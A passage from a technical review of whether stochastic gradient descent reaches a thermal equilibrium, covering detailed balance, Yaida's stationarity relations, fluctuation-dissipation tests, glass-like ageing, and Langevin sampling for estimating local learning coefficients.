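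The problem remains at the learning rate η*. SGD then has a variance of 2/(11n) in both directions, whereas the posterior at β = 1 has a variance of 1/n along x and 1/(10n) along y. SGD's variance is therefore 5.5 times too small along x and about 1.8 times too large along y.

Yet this model satisfies detailed balance if the noise is Gaussian, because the two weights move independently and a weight moving along a line cannot circulate. The stationary density is proportional to exp[−(x² + y²)/0.01]. SGD has therefore reached a Boltzmann equilibrium, but its energy function is a round bowl instead of the elongated bowl of the actual loss.

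Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, saw the same pattern in a real network. They continued training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, and plotted its path along two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. The path spread about equally along both, as expected if the noise is proportional to curvature, but they judged this by eye and for only two of the network's millions of directions.

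The Boltzmann claim also fails along directions in which the loss is constant, a case that the fourth assumption of Mandt and colleagues rules out. For instance, a Boltzmann distribution gives the same density to all equivalent scalings of the weights into and out of a rectified linear unit. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that SGD instead drifts towards settings where the noise in the two layers balances, and that any nonzero noise eventually has this effect.

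### When the weights circulate

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, dropped the assumptions of quadratic loss and constant noise. They assumed that a unique stationary distribution exists and defined a potential Φ by writing the distribution as exp[−Φ(w)/T], with T = η/(2b). They proved that Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise is isotropic. SGD therefore spends most of its time near the minima of Φ, which need not be minima of the loss.

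They also measured the noise in small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the eigenvalues of C were distinguishable from zero, so almost all of the noise lay in a small subspace. This rules out isotropic noise and undermines the exact correction of Mandt and colleagues, because C⁻¹ does not exist if some directions have no noise. The eigenvalues barely changed between 20 per cent of the way through training and the end, which fits the assumption of a constant C, although the directions they belong to could still have changed.

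Uneven noise does not always make the weights circulate, as the two-weight model shows. For a quadratic loss and constant Gaussian noise, they circulate exactly when H and C do not commute (HC ≠ CH). H and C commute when a single set of perpendicular axes diagonalises both.

Detailed balance fails, for example, if the curvatures are still 1 and 10 but the kicks along x and y have a covariance of 2, so that x and y tend to move together. At η = 0.01, the pull of the loss shrinks x by 1 per cent per step and y by 10 per cent. After ten steps, the covariance between the old x and the new y has fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of its starting value, while the covariance between the old y and the new x has fallen only to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Reversing the order of the steps would swap these two numbers, so the forward and reversed sequences are statistically different, which detailed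 balance does not allow.

With uncorrelated kicks, both covariances would be zero, and with equal curvatures they would decay at the same rate. Circulation therefore requires noise that correlates directions of different curvature. The formula that Gross and colleagues use makes this explicit. With axes along the eigenvectors of H, the circulating part is

Qᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ (λᵢ − λⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

Isotropic noise commutes with every H, so the Boltzmann claim implies detailed balance near a minimum. Noise proportional to H also commutes with H, so detailed balance holds in that case too, but the stationary distribution is not the Boltzmann distribution of the loss.

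Chaudhari and Soatto argued that the weights of deep networks circulate, and that their most likely paths are closed loops. For evidence, they trained a small network for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) on images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and discarded the first 1,000 epochs. The weights stayed correlated over very long intervals, and the spectrum of their changes contained slow components that pure random motion would lack.

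Neither observation establishes loops. Even without circulation, a weight's position along a direction of curvature λ stays correlated with its earlier values for about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is very long in flat directions. A slow drift that has not yet died out would also add slow components to the spectrum. Chaudhari and Soatto also constructed a two-weight example that loops around a saddle point, but its noise is isotropic and its loops come from a rotating term in the drift. No loss function has a gradient with such a term, so the example does not show that SGD can loop.

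Kunin and colleagues dispute the closed loops on other grounds. In their theory of SGD with momentum, the weights oscillate along each direction at a rate set by the curvature in that direction. Because the many rates are unrelated, the combined path never closes. They found such oscillations in ResNet-18 and classed them as broken detailed balance. However, a pendulum in thermal equilibrium also swings, and a film of it played backwards shows another ordinary swing with the velocity reversed. Oscillation due to momentum is therefore weaker evidence against equilibrium than circulation among the weights themselves.

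The circulating part is often small in linear models, where researchers can compute it. In *Fluctuation-dissipation Type Theorem in Stochastic Linear Learning*, Han, Park and colleagues (2021) found that the ratio of the largest entry of Q to the largest entry of the noise matrix was 0.12 for MNIST, 0.096 for CIFAR-10 and 0.045 for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. On synthetic data, Gross and colleagues found that detailed balance is a reasonable approximation when there are at least twice as many examples as weights, but a poor one when the numbers are nearly equal.

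So describing a model with a single temperature can fail badly even when its weights hardly circulate. We can infer little from these results about large networks, which often have more weights than examples. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) treats persistent currents as a basic way that deep learning departs from equilibrium, and researchers tested the equilibrium assumptions directly that year.

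### What follows from stationarity alone

Yaida avoided these disputes by assuming only stationarity, which leaves the average of any observable unchanged by a training step. Write g for the gradient on a random batch, so that one step takes w to w − ηg. Then

⟨φ(w)⟩ = ⟨φ(w − ηg)⟩

The average on the right is over both the weights and the choice of batch. Yaida calls this result the master equation, and each choice of φ gives a specific relation.

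Choosing φ = w gives ⟨∇L⟩ = 0, because the average of g over batches is the full gradient. Next choose the product of two weights, φ = wᵢwⱼ. After the step it becomes

(wᵢ − ηgᵢ)(wⱼ − ηgⱼ) = wᵢwⱼ − η(wᵢgⱼ + wⱼgᵢ) + η²gᵢgⱼ

The average of wᵢwⱼ cancels from the two sides of the master equation. Dividing what remains by η gives

⟨wᵢ ∂ⱼL⟩ + ⟨wⱼ ∂ᵢL⟩ = η⟨gᵢgⱼ⟩

Setting i = j and adding up over all the weights produces the first relation:

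⟨w · ∇L⟩ = (η/2) ⟨|g|²⟩

The left side measures how strongly the loss pulls the weights inwards, and the right side measures how strongly the finite random steps push them outwards. The relation is exact for any learning rate, loss or noise distribution. For a quadratic loss centred at zero, the version with separate indices i and j becomes the covariance equation of Mandt and colleagues, except that ⟨gᵢgⱼ⟩ includes the square of the full gradient as well as the noise.

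That addition slightly changes the two-weight model. With b = 1, the exact variance in a direction of curvature λ is η/(2 − ηλ). At η = 0.01, the variance is 0.00503 along x and 0.00526 along y. Both sides of the first relation equal 0.0577, so the relation holds even though the model has no single temperature. At η = 0.1, the variances are 0.053 and 0.1, so the fluctuations in the two directions are nearly equal only when the steps are small.

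The second relation comes from choosing the loss itself. Expanding L(w − ηg) in powers of η gives

L(w) − η g · ∇L + (η²/2) gᵀHg − …

Averaging and cancelling as before leaves

⟨|∇L|²⟩ = (η/2) ⟨gᵀHg⟩ + terms of order η² and higher

On average, moving downhill lowers the loss by as much as the random steps across a curved surface raise it. At small learning rates, a plot of the average squared gradient against η is therefore a straight line through the origin, and its slope measures the curvature in the directions where the noise is strongest. Where the plot bends, the curvature or the noise changes over the region that SGD explores, which Yaida calls anharmonicity.

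### The tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yaida tested the relations on two small classifiers, both trained with batches of 100 images. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on MNIST by plain SGD. The other had three convolutional layers and was trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD with momentum, which slightly changes the form of the first relation. Both losses included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, this kind of classifier can keep lowering its loss by growing its weights indefinitely, and no stationary distribution exists.

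Yaida first trained each network for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. He then lowered the rate in stages, down to 0.003 for MNIST and 0.0001 for CIFAR-10, with 200 to 1,000 epochs at each stage. At every step he recorded w · g and (η/2)|g|², or the latter's equivalent with momentum, and averaged each quantity over the second half of the run so far.

The two averages converged on each other at every learning rate he showed, but took longer at smaller rates. This is expected in a quadratic bowl, where a direction of curvature λ needs about 1/(ηλ) steps to settle at learning rate η. Training commonly finishes at a low learning rate, where the network takes longest to become stationary.

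In the plots for the second relation, the average squared gradient was proportional to the learning rate up to about 0.01 for the MNIST network, but the CIFAR-10 plot was already bending at about 0.001. The setting that Mandt and colleagues analysed, a quadratic loss with constant noise, therefore describes SGD on the CIFAR-10 network only at very small learning rates.

Yaida also used the first relation to decide when to lower the learning rate. At the end of each epoch, his scheduler compares the two running averages. If they agree to within 1 per cent, it cuts the rate by 10 per cent and restarts the averages. In runs without momentum, the scheduler reached accuracy comparable to that of a preset schedule that cut the rate tenfold every 100 epochs. It eventually did better than AMSGrad, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. On CIFAR-10, progress was slow at first. Loosening the threshold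 to 10 per cent and cutting the rate by 30 per cent each time sped it up, but somewhat reduced accuracy on new images.

### Can a differential equation replace SGD?

Mandt and colleagues, and Chaudhari and Soatto, replaced SGD with an SDE, but Yaida objected that no limit justifies this. Over a short time dt, an SDE adds a drift proportional to dt and random noise proportional to √dt. The noise is much larger than the drift over short times, so it remains as dt goes to zero. In SGD, the learning rate η multiplies both the gradient and its noise. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, each adding noise with variance proportional to η², so the total variance is proportional to η and vanishes in the limit, leaving smooth descent without noise. The SDE treatments keep η finite in the noise while sending it to zero elsewhere, which Yaida calls inconsistent.

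The SDE omits the square of the full gradient from ⟨gᵢgⱼ⟩, so his objection has a measurable consequence. Yaida accepts that the omission hardly matters when the noise is Gaussian and η times the curvature is much less than 1. In the two-weight model, η times the curvature along y is 0.1 when η = 0.01, and the SDE underestimates the variance by 5 per cent. When η = 0.1, the product is 1 and the SDE gives half the true variance.

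One can also defend the SDE as an approximation at a fixed learning rate η, without taking a limit. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) matches SGD to an equation whose noise depends on η. But Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) pointed out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that the proofs of this approximation cover only unrealistically small learning rates.

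Li and colleagues therefore devised a simulation that gradually changes SGD into the SDE. It divides the learning rate by a number l and combines the gradients of two batches to amplify the noise by the right amount. At l = 1 it is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it converges to the SDE. For image classifiers in standard settings, test accuracy stayed the same as l increased.

This is good evidence that the SDE captures how well such networks perform, but weaker evidence about the covariances of their weights, since two distributions of weights can have the same accuracy and different covariances. Li and colleagues also found that in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, the approximation fails if the full gradient is too large relative to the noise, as happens with large batches and learning rates. This agrees with Yaida's objection, because the term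 that the SDE omits is the square of the full gradient.

### How a drifting network can pass the test

Yaida cautions that his relations are necessary for stationarity but not sufficient. A short calculation for plain SGD shows how much the first relation can miss. After one step, the squared length of the weight vector is |w|² − 2ηw · g + η²|g|². Rearranging this and averaging over K steps gives

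average of [w · g − (η/2)|g|²] = (|w|² at the start − |w|² at the end) / (2ηK)

The gap between Yaida's two running averages is therefore the net change in |w|², divided by 2ηK. The test detects whether the weight vector is getting longer or shorter, so a network could still pass if its weights moved far while the vector's length stayed constant. The gap also shrinks to zero if |w|² keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than linearly in the number of steps.

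Other observables in the master equation would detect some of this movement, but no finite set of relations can rule out every kind of movement. A stationary distribution may also cover only part of weight space. Yaida expects many separate stationary distributions around different minima at small learning rates, so the one SGD reaches would depend on its earlier training.

A network's parameters can keep changing after its performance has levelled off. Kunin and colleagues took five standard image classifiers at that stage and trained them for ten more epochs. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. In a stationary distribution of finite width, that distance would eventually level off. If these networks have stationary distributions, ten epochs were too few to explore them.

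## Measuring fluctuation against response in SGD, 2018 to 2023

A training run can satisfy Yaida's relations and still respond to a force in ways that its fluctuations do not predict. Physicists therefore test for equilibrium by switching on a small force, measuring how far an observable has moved after a time t, and comparing that with a run without the force.

For a network, a force of size h on an observable φ means subtracting hφ from the loss. Let M(t) be the resulting shift in the average of φ per unit of force, and let C(t) be the covariance, without the force, between φ at one moment and φ a time t later. Adding up the dynamic fluctuation-dissipation theorem over time gives

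M(t) = [C(0) − C(t)] / T

where T is the temperature. At equilibrium, a plot of M against C is therefore a straight line with slope −1/T, and every observable gives the same T.

Out of equilibrium, the slope still gives an effective temperature, but that temperature may change along the curve or differ between observables. Both happen in the two-weight model from the previous section. The plots for x and y are straight lines whose slopes give the temperatures found there, 0.005 for x and 0.05 for y, but the plot for x + y bends. Its slope gives a temperature of 0.0275 while both weights are responding, and 0.005 once y has settled and only x is still responding.

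Checking only the fluctuations cannot detect this. For example, Han and colleagues found that the covariance equation for SGD holds closely, up to an overall constant, in linear models trained on three image datasets. They call the equation a "fluctuation-dissipation type" theorem, but they did not apply a force.

### Does a network relax like a glass?

Glasses are the best-known systems that fail the test. When a liquid cools too fast to crystallise, its molecules keep rearranging, but ever more slowly. Physicists call this ageing. An ageing system is not stationary, because a given amount of change takes longer as the system gets older.

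In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi, Sagun, Geiger and colleagues looked for ageing in networks trained by SGD at a fixed learning rate. They trained each network for a waiting time, then measured the mean squared distance its weights moved over a further time t. In a stationary system, this distance depends only on t. Their four networks ranged from a toy model with one hidden layer of 10,000 units to a ResNet-18 with about 20 million weights.

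Training went through three stages. At first the loss barely moved. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights aged during this fall. Once the loss was near zero, the ageing stopped, and the curves for different waiting times coincided when divided by the strength of the gradient noise at the start of each measurement.

The p-spin model, a standard model of a glass, gets stuck far above its lowest energy and keeps ageing, and its displacement plateaus while it is trapped. The networks instead reached almost the lowest possible loss and showed no plateau. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows down because more and more directions become flat, not because the weights must cross barriers. The toy network supports this conclusion because it also aged, even though theory suggests that such a wide network has no barriers. When they cut it to 10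 hidden units, it could no longer fit its CIFAR-10 training images, and its weights did move like a glass.

The last stage is limited evidence for stationarity, because the curves coincided only after the rescaling, which means the noise was still changing. The ResNet-18 run was too short to reach this stage cleanly, and the curves for deeper networks coincided less well.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, revisited the comparison with glasses using about 10,000 small networks, most of them trained to tell odd digits from even ones. To measure motion, they replaced SGD's noise with thermal noise, so that the stationary state was a Boltzmann distribution. They found no evidence of the temporary trapping that produces a plateau in glasses. A small plateau appeared at low temperatures, but it persisted without noise, so they attributed it to the shape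 of the loss. The time the weights took to decorrelate did not diverge at any temperature above zero. At low temperatures, networks aged if they were too small to fit the data or were trained with a penalty on large weights. Networks large enough to fit the data and trained without the penalty did not age at all. This broadly agrees with the 2018 results, in which large networks aged only while the loss was falling.

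The low-temperature ageing also matters for sampling. Although the noise in those runs was the right kind for a Boltzmann distribution, the networks had not settled after waiting times of up to 150,000 steps.

### An effective temperature for SGD

Unlike the two comparisons with glasses, *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Mignacco and Urbani, 2021) applied a force, in a model simple enough to solve. The data come from two Gaussian clouds centred on opposite points, and a single layer of weights is trained to tell them apart. The loss on an example is zero if the network classifies it correctly by a set margin, and otherwise grows as the square of the shortfall. A further term penalises large weights.

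As the numbers of weights and examples go to infinity in a fixed ratio, the correlation and response functions obey a closed set of equations called dynamical mean-field theory, which Mignacco and Urbani solved numerically. Both functions are averages over all the weights, and the response function describes the effect of an infinitesimal force on each weight.

If there are too many examples for the network to fit, SGD reaches a stationary state. In that state, the plot of response against correlation was a straight line, so one effective temperature described the averaged weights at every time scale. The temperature was about 0.015 with six examples per weight, a tenth of the data in each batch and a learning rate of 0.1.

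This was a fairly easy case for a single temperature to fit, because at those settings the penalty contributes a curvature of 1 in every direction and the data add at most about 1.2 in nearly all of them. Curvatures in a deep network vary far more, and the two-weight model shows that such variation can bend the line. The experiment also did not test whether a different observable, such as the loss on one example, has the same effective temperature.

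The effective temperature rose with the learning rate and approached zero as the learning rate did. Mignacco and Urbani were surprised to find that it was highest for intermediate batch sizes and fell towards zero for both very small and very large ones. The formula in the previous section predicts that smaller batches always give a higher temperature.

The difference probably arises because that formula assumes SGD averages the gradients in a batch, while this model sums them. If each example enters the batch with probability f, the variance of the sum is proportional to f(1 − f), which is largest at f = 1/2. Averaging would divide this variance by f², so it would fall steadily as f grows.

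The same study also examined persistent SGD, a variant in which each example stays in the batch for a while before leaving. The plot for this variant was curved, because the effective temperature was low at short time scales and levelled off only at times longer than examples typically stay in the batch. Longer persistence raised the final value, because the weights have time to settle into a minimum of the current batch's loss and the gradient is then large when the batch changes.

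When the network can fit every example and there is no penalty, the gradients all vanish, the weights stop, and the effective temperature is zero. A covariance computed from the end of such a run would also be zero, even if the network would respond strongly to new data. To compare noise levels in this regime, Mignacco and Urbani instead trained two copies of the network from the same starting point on different random batches and measured how far apart they ended up. For persistent SGD, this distance depended on persistence and batch size much as the effective temperature had.

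They warn that the effective temperature may not be a temperature in the thermodynamic sense, which is still an open question for out-of-equilibrium systems in general. They use it only to measure how noisy SGD is.

Other work calculates a temperature from assumptions instead of measuring it. Musso (2020), in *Stochastic gradient descent with random learning rate*, assumed equilibrium and isotropic noise and obtained a temperature of ηD / [2b(1 − μ)], where D is the noise variance, b the batch size and μ the momentum. Musso doubts both assumptions but found the formula useful for predicting which settings train a network equally well. That success is only weak evidence that the network's fluctuations match its responses.

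### Larger fluctuations in steeper directions

In a Boltzmann distribution, weights fluctuate most in the directions where the loss is flattest. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that weights fluctuated most in the steepest directions in a small network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 50 units each. They recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten epochs late in training, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these weights varied most. The weights drifted steadily along the first direction and wandered randomly along the others.

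The flatness F of a direction is the width of the region in which the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its minimum. Across several batch sizes and learning rates, the variance of the weights along a direction was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, so a direction twice as flat had about 1/16 of the variance. Under a Boltzmann distribution it would have had four times the variance, because the variance would be inversely proportional to the curvature, which is proportional to F⁻².

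The effect is also stronger than in the two-weight model, where noise proportional to curvature gave equal variances in both directions. Feng and Tu explain it by treating each batch's loss as a randomly shifted and reshaped copy of the overall loss. In a steep direction, a small shift of the minimum produces a large gradient, so the weights receive larger random updates. Their calculation gives a variance proportional to F⁻², and they attribute the gap between this and the measured relation to the calculation's simplifications.

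Their explanation also assumes that the pull of the loss is too weak to matter over the ten epochs. If so, the weights did not have time to reach their stationary variance, and even thermal noise would have spread them roughly equally in every direction rather than in proportion to F². The measured relation is still good evidence that the gradient noise is stronger in steep directions, but it overstates the contrast with equilibrium.

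The inverse relation between variance and flatness also appears when the noise comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, rather than from batch sampling. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports this for several dropout rates, learning rates and network structures.

In 2023, Gross and colleagues derived the relation for a two-layer linear network, after showing that one layer is not enough to produce it. In the one-layer network, with a finite number of examples, label errors correlate the noise in different directions. The weights therefore fluctuate unevenly, but the directions of largest fluctuation are not consistently steep or flat. The fluctuations become nearly even only when there are about 100 times as many examples as weights.

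In a two-layer network, the weights in one layer determine how strongly the loss depends on those in the other. The smallest case has one weight in each layer, so the network multiplies its input by the product ab. If training has reached a = 1 and b = 3, a small change in a alters the product three times as much as the same change in b, so the curvature is nine times as large along a. The gradient from any batch is also three times as large for a, and the updates to the two weights are perfectly correlated because both come from the same error in the product. The weights therefore move back and forth along a single line, on which a travels three times as far as b. This makes the variance of a nine times that of b, although a is the steeper direction. The variance is thus proportional to F⁻², where F is the width.

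In this example, F describes how fast the loss rises if a changes while b stays fixed. It does not measure response, because a steady force on a would also let b change, and the loss does not limit how far a can move as long as the product stays at 3. In networks with several layers, an inverse relation between variance and flatness is therefore a sign that the noise is not thermal, but it does not directly measure fluctuation against response.

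### The response formula for stationary systems

A system's fluctuations can determine its response even when it is not in equilibrium. If SGD has a smooth stationary distribution ρ, the general covariance formula applies, but using it requires knowing how a force changes ρ, which is what the calculation is meant to find. Agarwal avoided this circularity in 1972 with a formula that requires only the undisturbed ρ. Seifert and Speck (2009), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem in Nonequilibrium Steady States*, credit him with the first general discussion of the theorem for such states.

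Imagine many copies of a network whose weights follow ρ, and nudge every copy by a small amount ε in a direction u. The density at w becomes

ρ(w − εu) ≈ ρ(w)[1 − ε u · ∇log ρ(w)]

The nudge therefore has the same effect as reweighting the undisturbed copies by the factor in brackets. After t more steps, the average of φ differs from its undisturbed value by −ε⟨φ(w_t) u · ∇log ρ(w₀)⟩. A constant force of size h along u adds a nudge of ηh at every step, so the eventual response per unit of force is the sum

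−η Σₜ ⟨φ(w_t) u · ∇log ρ(w₀)⟩, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term is a covariance because the average of ∇log ρ is zero. If ρ is the Boltzmann distribution of the loss, ∇log ρ equals −∇L/T, and the formula reduces to the equilibrium theorem.

In the two-weight model, ρ is a round Gaussian with variance 0.005, so ∇log ρ = −200w. At η = 0.01, the correlation of x with its starting value shrinks by 1 per cent per step, and the correlations add up to 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. Multiplying by 200 and by η gives a response of 1. For y, the correlation shrinks by 10 per cent per step, so the sum is 0.05 and the response is 0.1. Both responses are correct, whereas any single temperature gives the wrong response for at least one weight. The two weights have the same variance, so the difference comes entirely from how quickly their correlations decay, which cannot be determined from a shuffled collection of SGD's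 weights.

The gradient ∇log ρ is hard to obtain because ρ is typically unknown, as Seifert (2012) notes in *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines*. *Driven Soft Matter* (2010) states that neither experiments nor simulations generally provide ρ for systems with many degrees of freedom. Running SGD easily produces samples from ρ, but these samples do not directly give ∇log ρ.

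Approximating ρ as a Gaussian is impractical for large networks because it requires estimating and inverting the covariance matrix of the weights. For a ResNet-18 with 20 million weights, that matrix has 4 × 10¹⁴ entries, and inverting the estimate would require more independent samples than there are weights. Even with enough samples, the inverse may not exist. In the example with a and b, the fluctuations lie on a line, so ρ has no smooth density across the plane and the formula gives no answer for a force that pushes the weights off the line. The formula also fails for a network that has fitted all its data and whose weights have stopped changing.

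Later versions of the formula use the probabilities of whole trajectories. *Generalized Fluctuation-Dissipation relations holding in non-equilibrium dynamics* (2021) describes one that splits the response into an "entropic" part, linked to dissipation, and a "frenetic" part, linked to how actively the system moves. These versions require knowing the noise in each step instead of ρ. For SGD, modeling that noise as Gaussian again requires inverting a covariance matrix, this time of the gradients. Chaudhari and Soatto had found that nearly all of the gradient noise lies in a small subspace, so this matrix is close to singular.

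These obstacles do not arise for the local posterior, whose logarithm is known up to a constant, although its response may differ from SGD's.

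## Sampling around a single trained network

Researchers who measure susceptibilities on real networks use SGD only to produce the trained network w*. They then sample the local posterior around w* with a separate algorithm, which avoids relying on SGD's own distribution over weights. The equilibrium is that of the sampling algorithm, so the measurement doesn't assume that training reached equilibrium. Only experiments can show whether the measured susceptibilities predict how the network would change under further training.

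### The Langevin sampler

The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, used it to sample around a single trained network. Each step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − (ε/2)[nβ ∇L_batch(w(t)) + γ(w(t) − w*)] + √ε ξ(t)

where ε is the step size and ξ(t) is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers.

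The term with nβ∇L_batch moves the weights downhill, as SGD would with a learning rate of εnβ/2. The term with γ pulls them back towards w*. The last term adds noise with variance ε in every direction, which sets the temperature. In a direction of curvature λ, the first two terms reduce the variance of the weights by about ε(nβλ + γ) times its current value at each step, while the noise increases it by ε. These effects balance when the variance is 1/(nβλ + γ), which is the variance of the local posterior in that direction.

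The added noise is isotropic, as the Boltzmann claim requires, while SGD's own noise is not. The variance of the added noise is proportional to ε, not ε², so the noise doesn't vanish as the steps become small, and Yaida's objection to differential equations doesn't apply. In that limit, the motion follows a differential equation whose stationary distribution is the local posterior.

A chain of SGLD steps starts at w*, which is not a typical sample, so researchers discard an initial stretch called the burn-in. They then record the observable and the losses on the probe examples at each remaining step, and compute the covariance between them. They can also run several chains from the same w* with different random numbers. Averaging the chains reduces random error, and disagreement between them suggests that they are too short or unstable. Chains that agree may still be wrong, because they share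 any error that comes from the settings. To study one component of a network, researchers let only that component's weights change.

### What the settings do to one weight

In the one-weight example, with loss w²/2 and nβ = 100, the average weight responded to the probe data at a rate of 2 per unit of h. Adding a penalty of γ = 100 centred on w* = 0 reduces the variance from 1/100 to 1/(100 + 100) = 0.005, χ from 0.02 to 0.01, and the response from 2 to 1.

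The penalty acts like 100 extra examples with mean 0 that stay in place when the probe data are introduced. In a direction of curvature λ, it multiplies the response by nβλ/(nβλ + γ). This factor is 1/2 here but would be 0.99 for a curvature of 100. A reported susceptibility is therefore hard to interpret without the values of nβ and γ.

The step size is different, because it affects only how well SGLD samples the chosen distribution. For this model we can calculate the errors. Suppose the data have variance 1 and each batch contains 10 examples drawn at random:

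| Step size ε | Bias in χ | Random error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +3% | 14% |
| 0.001 | +32% | 4% |
| 0.01 | +600% | 1% |

Most of the bias comes from the batches, whose gradient noise adds to the noise the sampler adds deliberately and makes the weight fluctuate too much. The rest comes from the finite step size, which makes the updates overshoot. With full-batch gradients, the bias would be 0.5, 5 and 100 per cent. At ε = 0.02 the overshoot no longer shrinks from one step to the next, and the chain diverges.

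The random error, by contrast, is larger when the steps are small. Successive samples are then nearly identical, so 10,000 steps at ε = 0.0001 give only about as much precision as 100 independent samples. Running longer chains or more of them reduces this error but not the bias. A repeatable estimate can therefore still be badly biased, as in the last row, where the estimate is the most repeatable and by far the least accurate.

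### The local learning coefficient

To test a sampler on a network, one needs a quantity with a known true value. The local learning coefficient (LLC) provides one in some models. Lau and colleagues define it through the volume of weight space near w* in which the loss exceeds L(w*) by less than some small amount s. As s shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like s raised to a power, and that power is the LLC. (In some cases there is also a logarithmic factor.)

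For a network with d weights, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is d/2 if the loss curves upward quadratically in every direction around the minimum. For a single weight with loss w⁴, the loss stays below s when |w| is less than s^(1/4), so the LLC is the exponent, 1/4. A lower LLC means that more of the nearby weight settings fit the data almost equally well.

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights can change without changing their predictions. Bayesian statistics normally charges a model (d/2) log n for having d parameters, and Watanabe showed that in these models the learning coefficient replaces d/2. He also showed that the average excess loss under the posterior, multiplied by nβ, approaches the same coefficient. Lau and colleagues turned this into an estimator that needs only samples:

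LLC estimate = nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The excess loss in this formula, L(w) − L(w*), is also a common observable for susceptibilities, so the same samples can supply both.

The estimate also depends on γ. In the one-weight example, it is 100 × 0.005 = 1/2 without a penalty, which is the correct value. At γ = 100 it is 1/4, which is the true value for the much flatter loss w⁴. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their estimator approaches the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not established what those conditions are. The definition of the LLC also involves a choice of scale. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the coefficients at its points, so widening the region can lower it.

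The true LLC is unknown for most networks, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models. They found that ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated LLCs. Training still influences the measurement because SGD determines the w* around which the sampler runs.

### How accurate is the sampling?

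Deep linear networks are the main test case. They multiply their input by several matrices with no nonlinear step between them, so they can compute only what one matrix could. Many sets of matrices have the same product, which gives the loss degenerate minima, and mathematicians have worked out the LLCs exactly. Lau and colleagues found that SGLD estimates agreed closely with theory in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. However, they compared each estimate with the lowest LLC of any optimal set of weights, which may differ from the LLC at the point they sampled around.

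Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing weights whose own LLCs they could calculate. They then compared SGLD with four related samplers. All five gave the right LLC on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, a significant fraction of its runs had diverged.

RMSPropSGLD, a variant of SGLD, worked over a wider range of step sizes. It scales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients, so one steep direction does not force tiny steps everywhere. It also ranked networks by LLC more reliably, which matters because most applications compare estimates. But it overestimated the LLC at typical optimal weights, where plain SGLD was accurate. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate optimal weights. A correction worked out at one kind of minimum could therefore worsen estimates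 at another.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also sampled individual attention heads in a small four-layer language model. Unlike SGLD, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed obviously, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers. The true LLC of this model is unknown, so the comparison is better evidence about stability than about accuracy.

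This distinction matters because researchers often choose settings that give stable chains. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tuned SGLD for numerical stability in four experiments and used step sizes ε from 0.0005 to 0.003, γ of 1 or 5, and 400 to 2,000 steps. In a direction where the loss is constant, only the penalty limits the weights, and they need about 2/(εγ) steps to spread out fully. The experiment with ε = 0.0005 and γ = 1 would need about 4,000 steps, but it ran for 400.

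Stopping early does little harm to an LLC estimate if the loss is constant in that direction. It would harm a susceptibility estimate if both the observable and the probe loss varied in that direction, because the chain would miss most of their covariance. A sampler can therefore do well on the LLC benchmark and still give poor susceptibilities. The benchmark also covers only deep linear networks, which Hitchcock and Hoogland point out don't show every kind of degeneracy.

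There is also no theoretical guarantee that SGLD converges in this setting. Convergence proofs generally assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, or something similar. This assumption fails for a deep linear network with N > 1 layers, because its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N.

SGLD can diverge, for example on the loss w⁴. With nβ = 100 and no penalty, the gradient part of each step multiplies w by 1 − 200εw². If |w| exceeds 0.1/√ε, each step lands on the opposite side of zero and further out, so the weight diverges. At ε = 0.01 this happens beyond |w| = 1, while a typical sample has |w| of about 0.2. At ε = 0.0001 the limit is 10, which a chain would almost never reach by chance. It eventually would in an unlimited run, so strict convergence fails at every step size, but chains of practical length can still sample the region near w* well. Hitchcock and Hoogland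 regard explaining why such chains succeed as an unsolved theoretical problem.

### From the training set to the population

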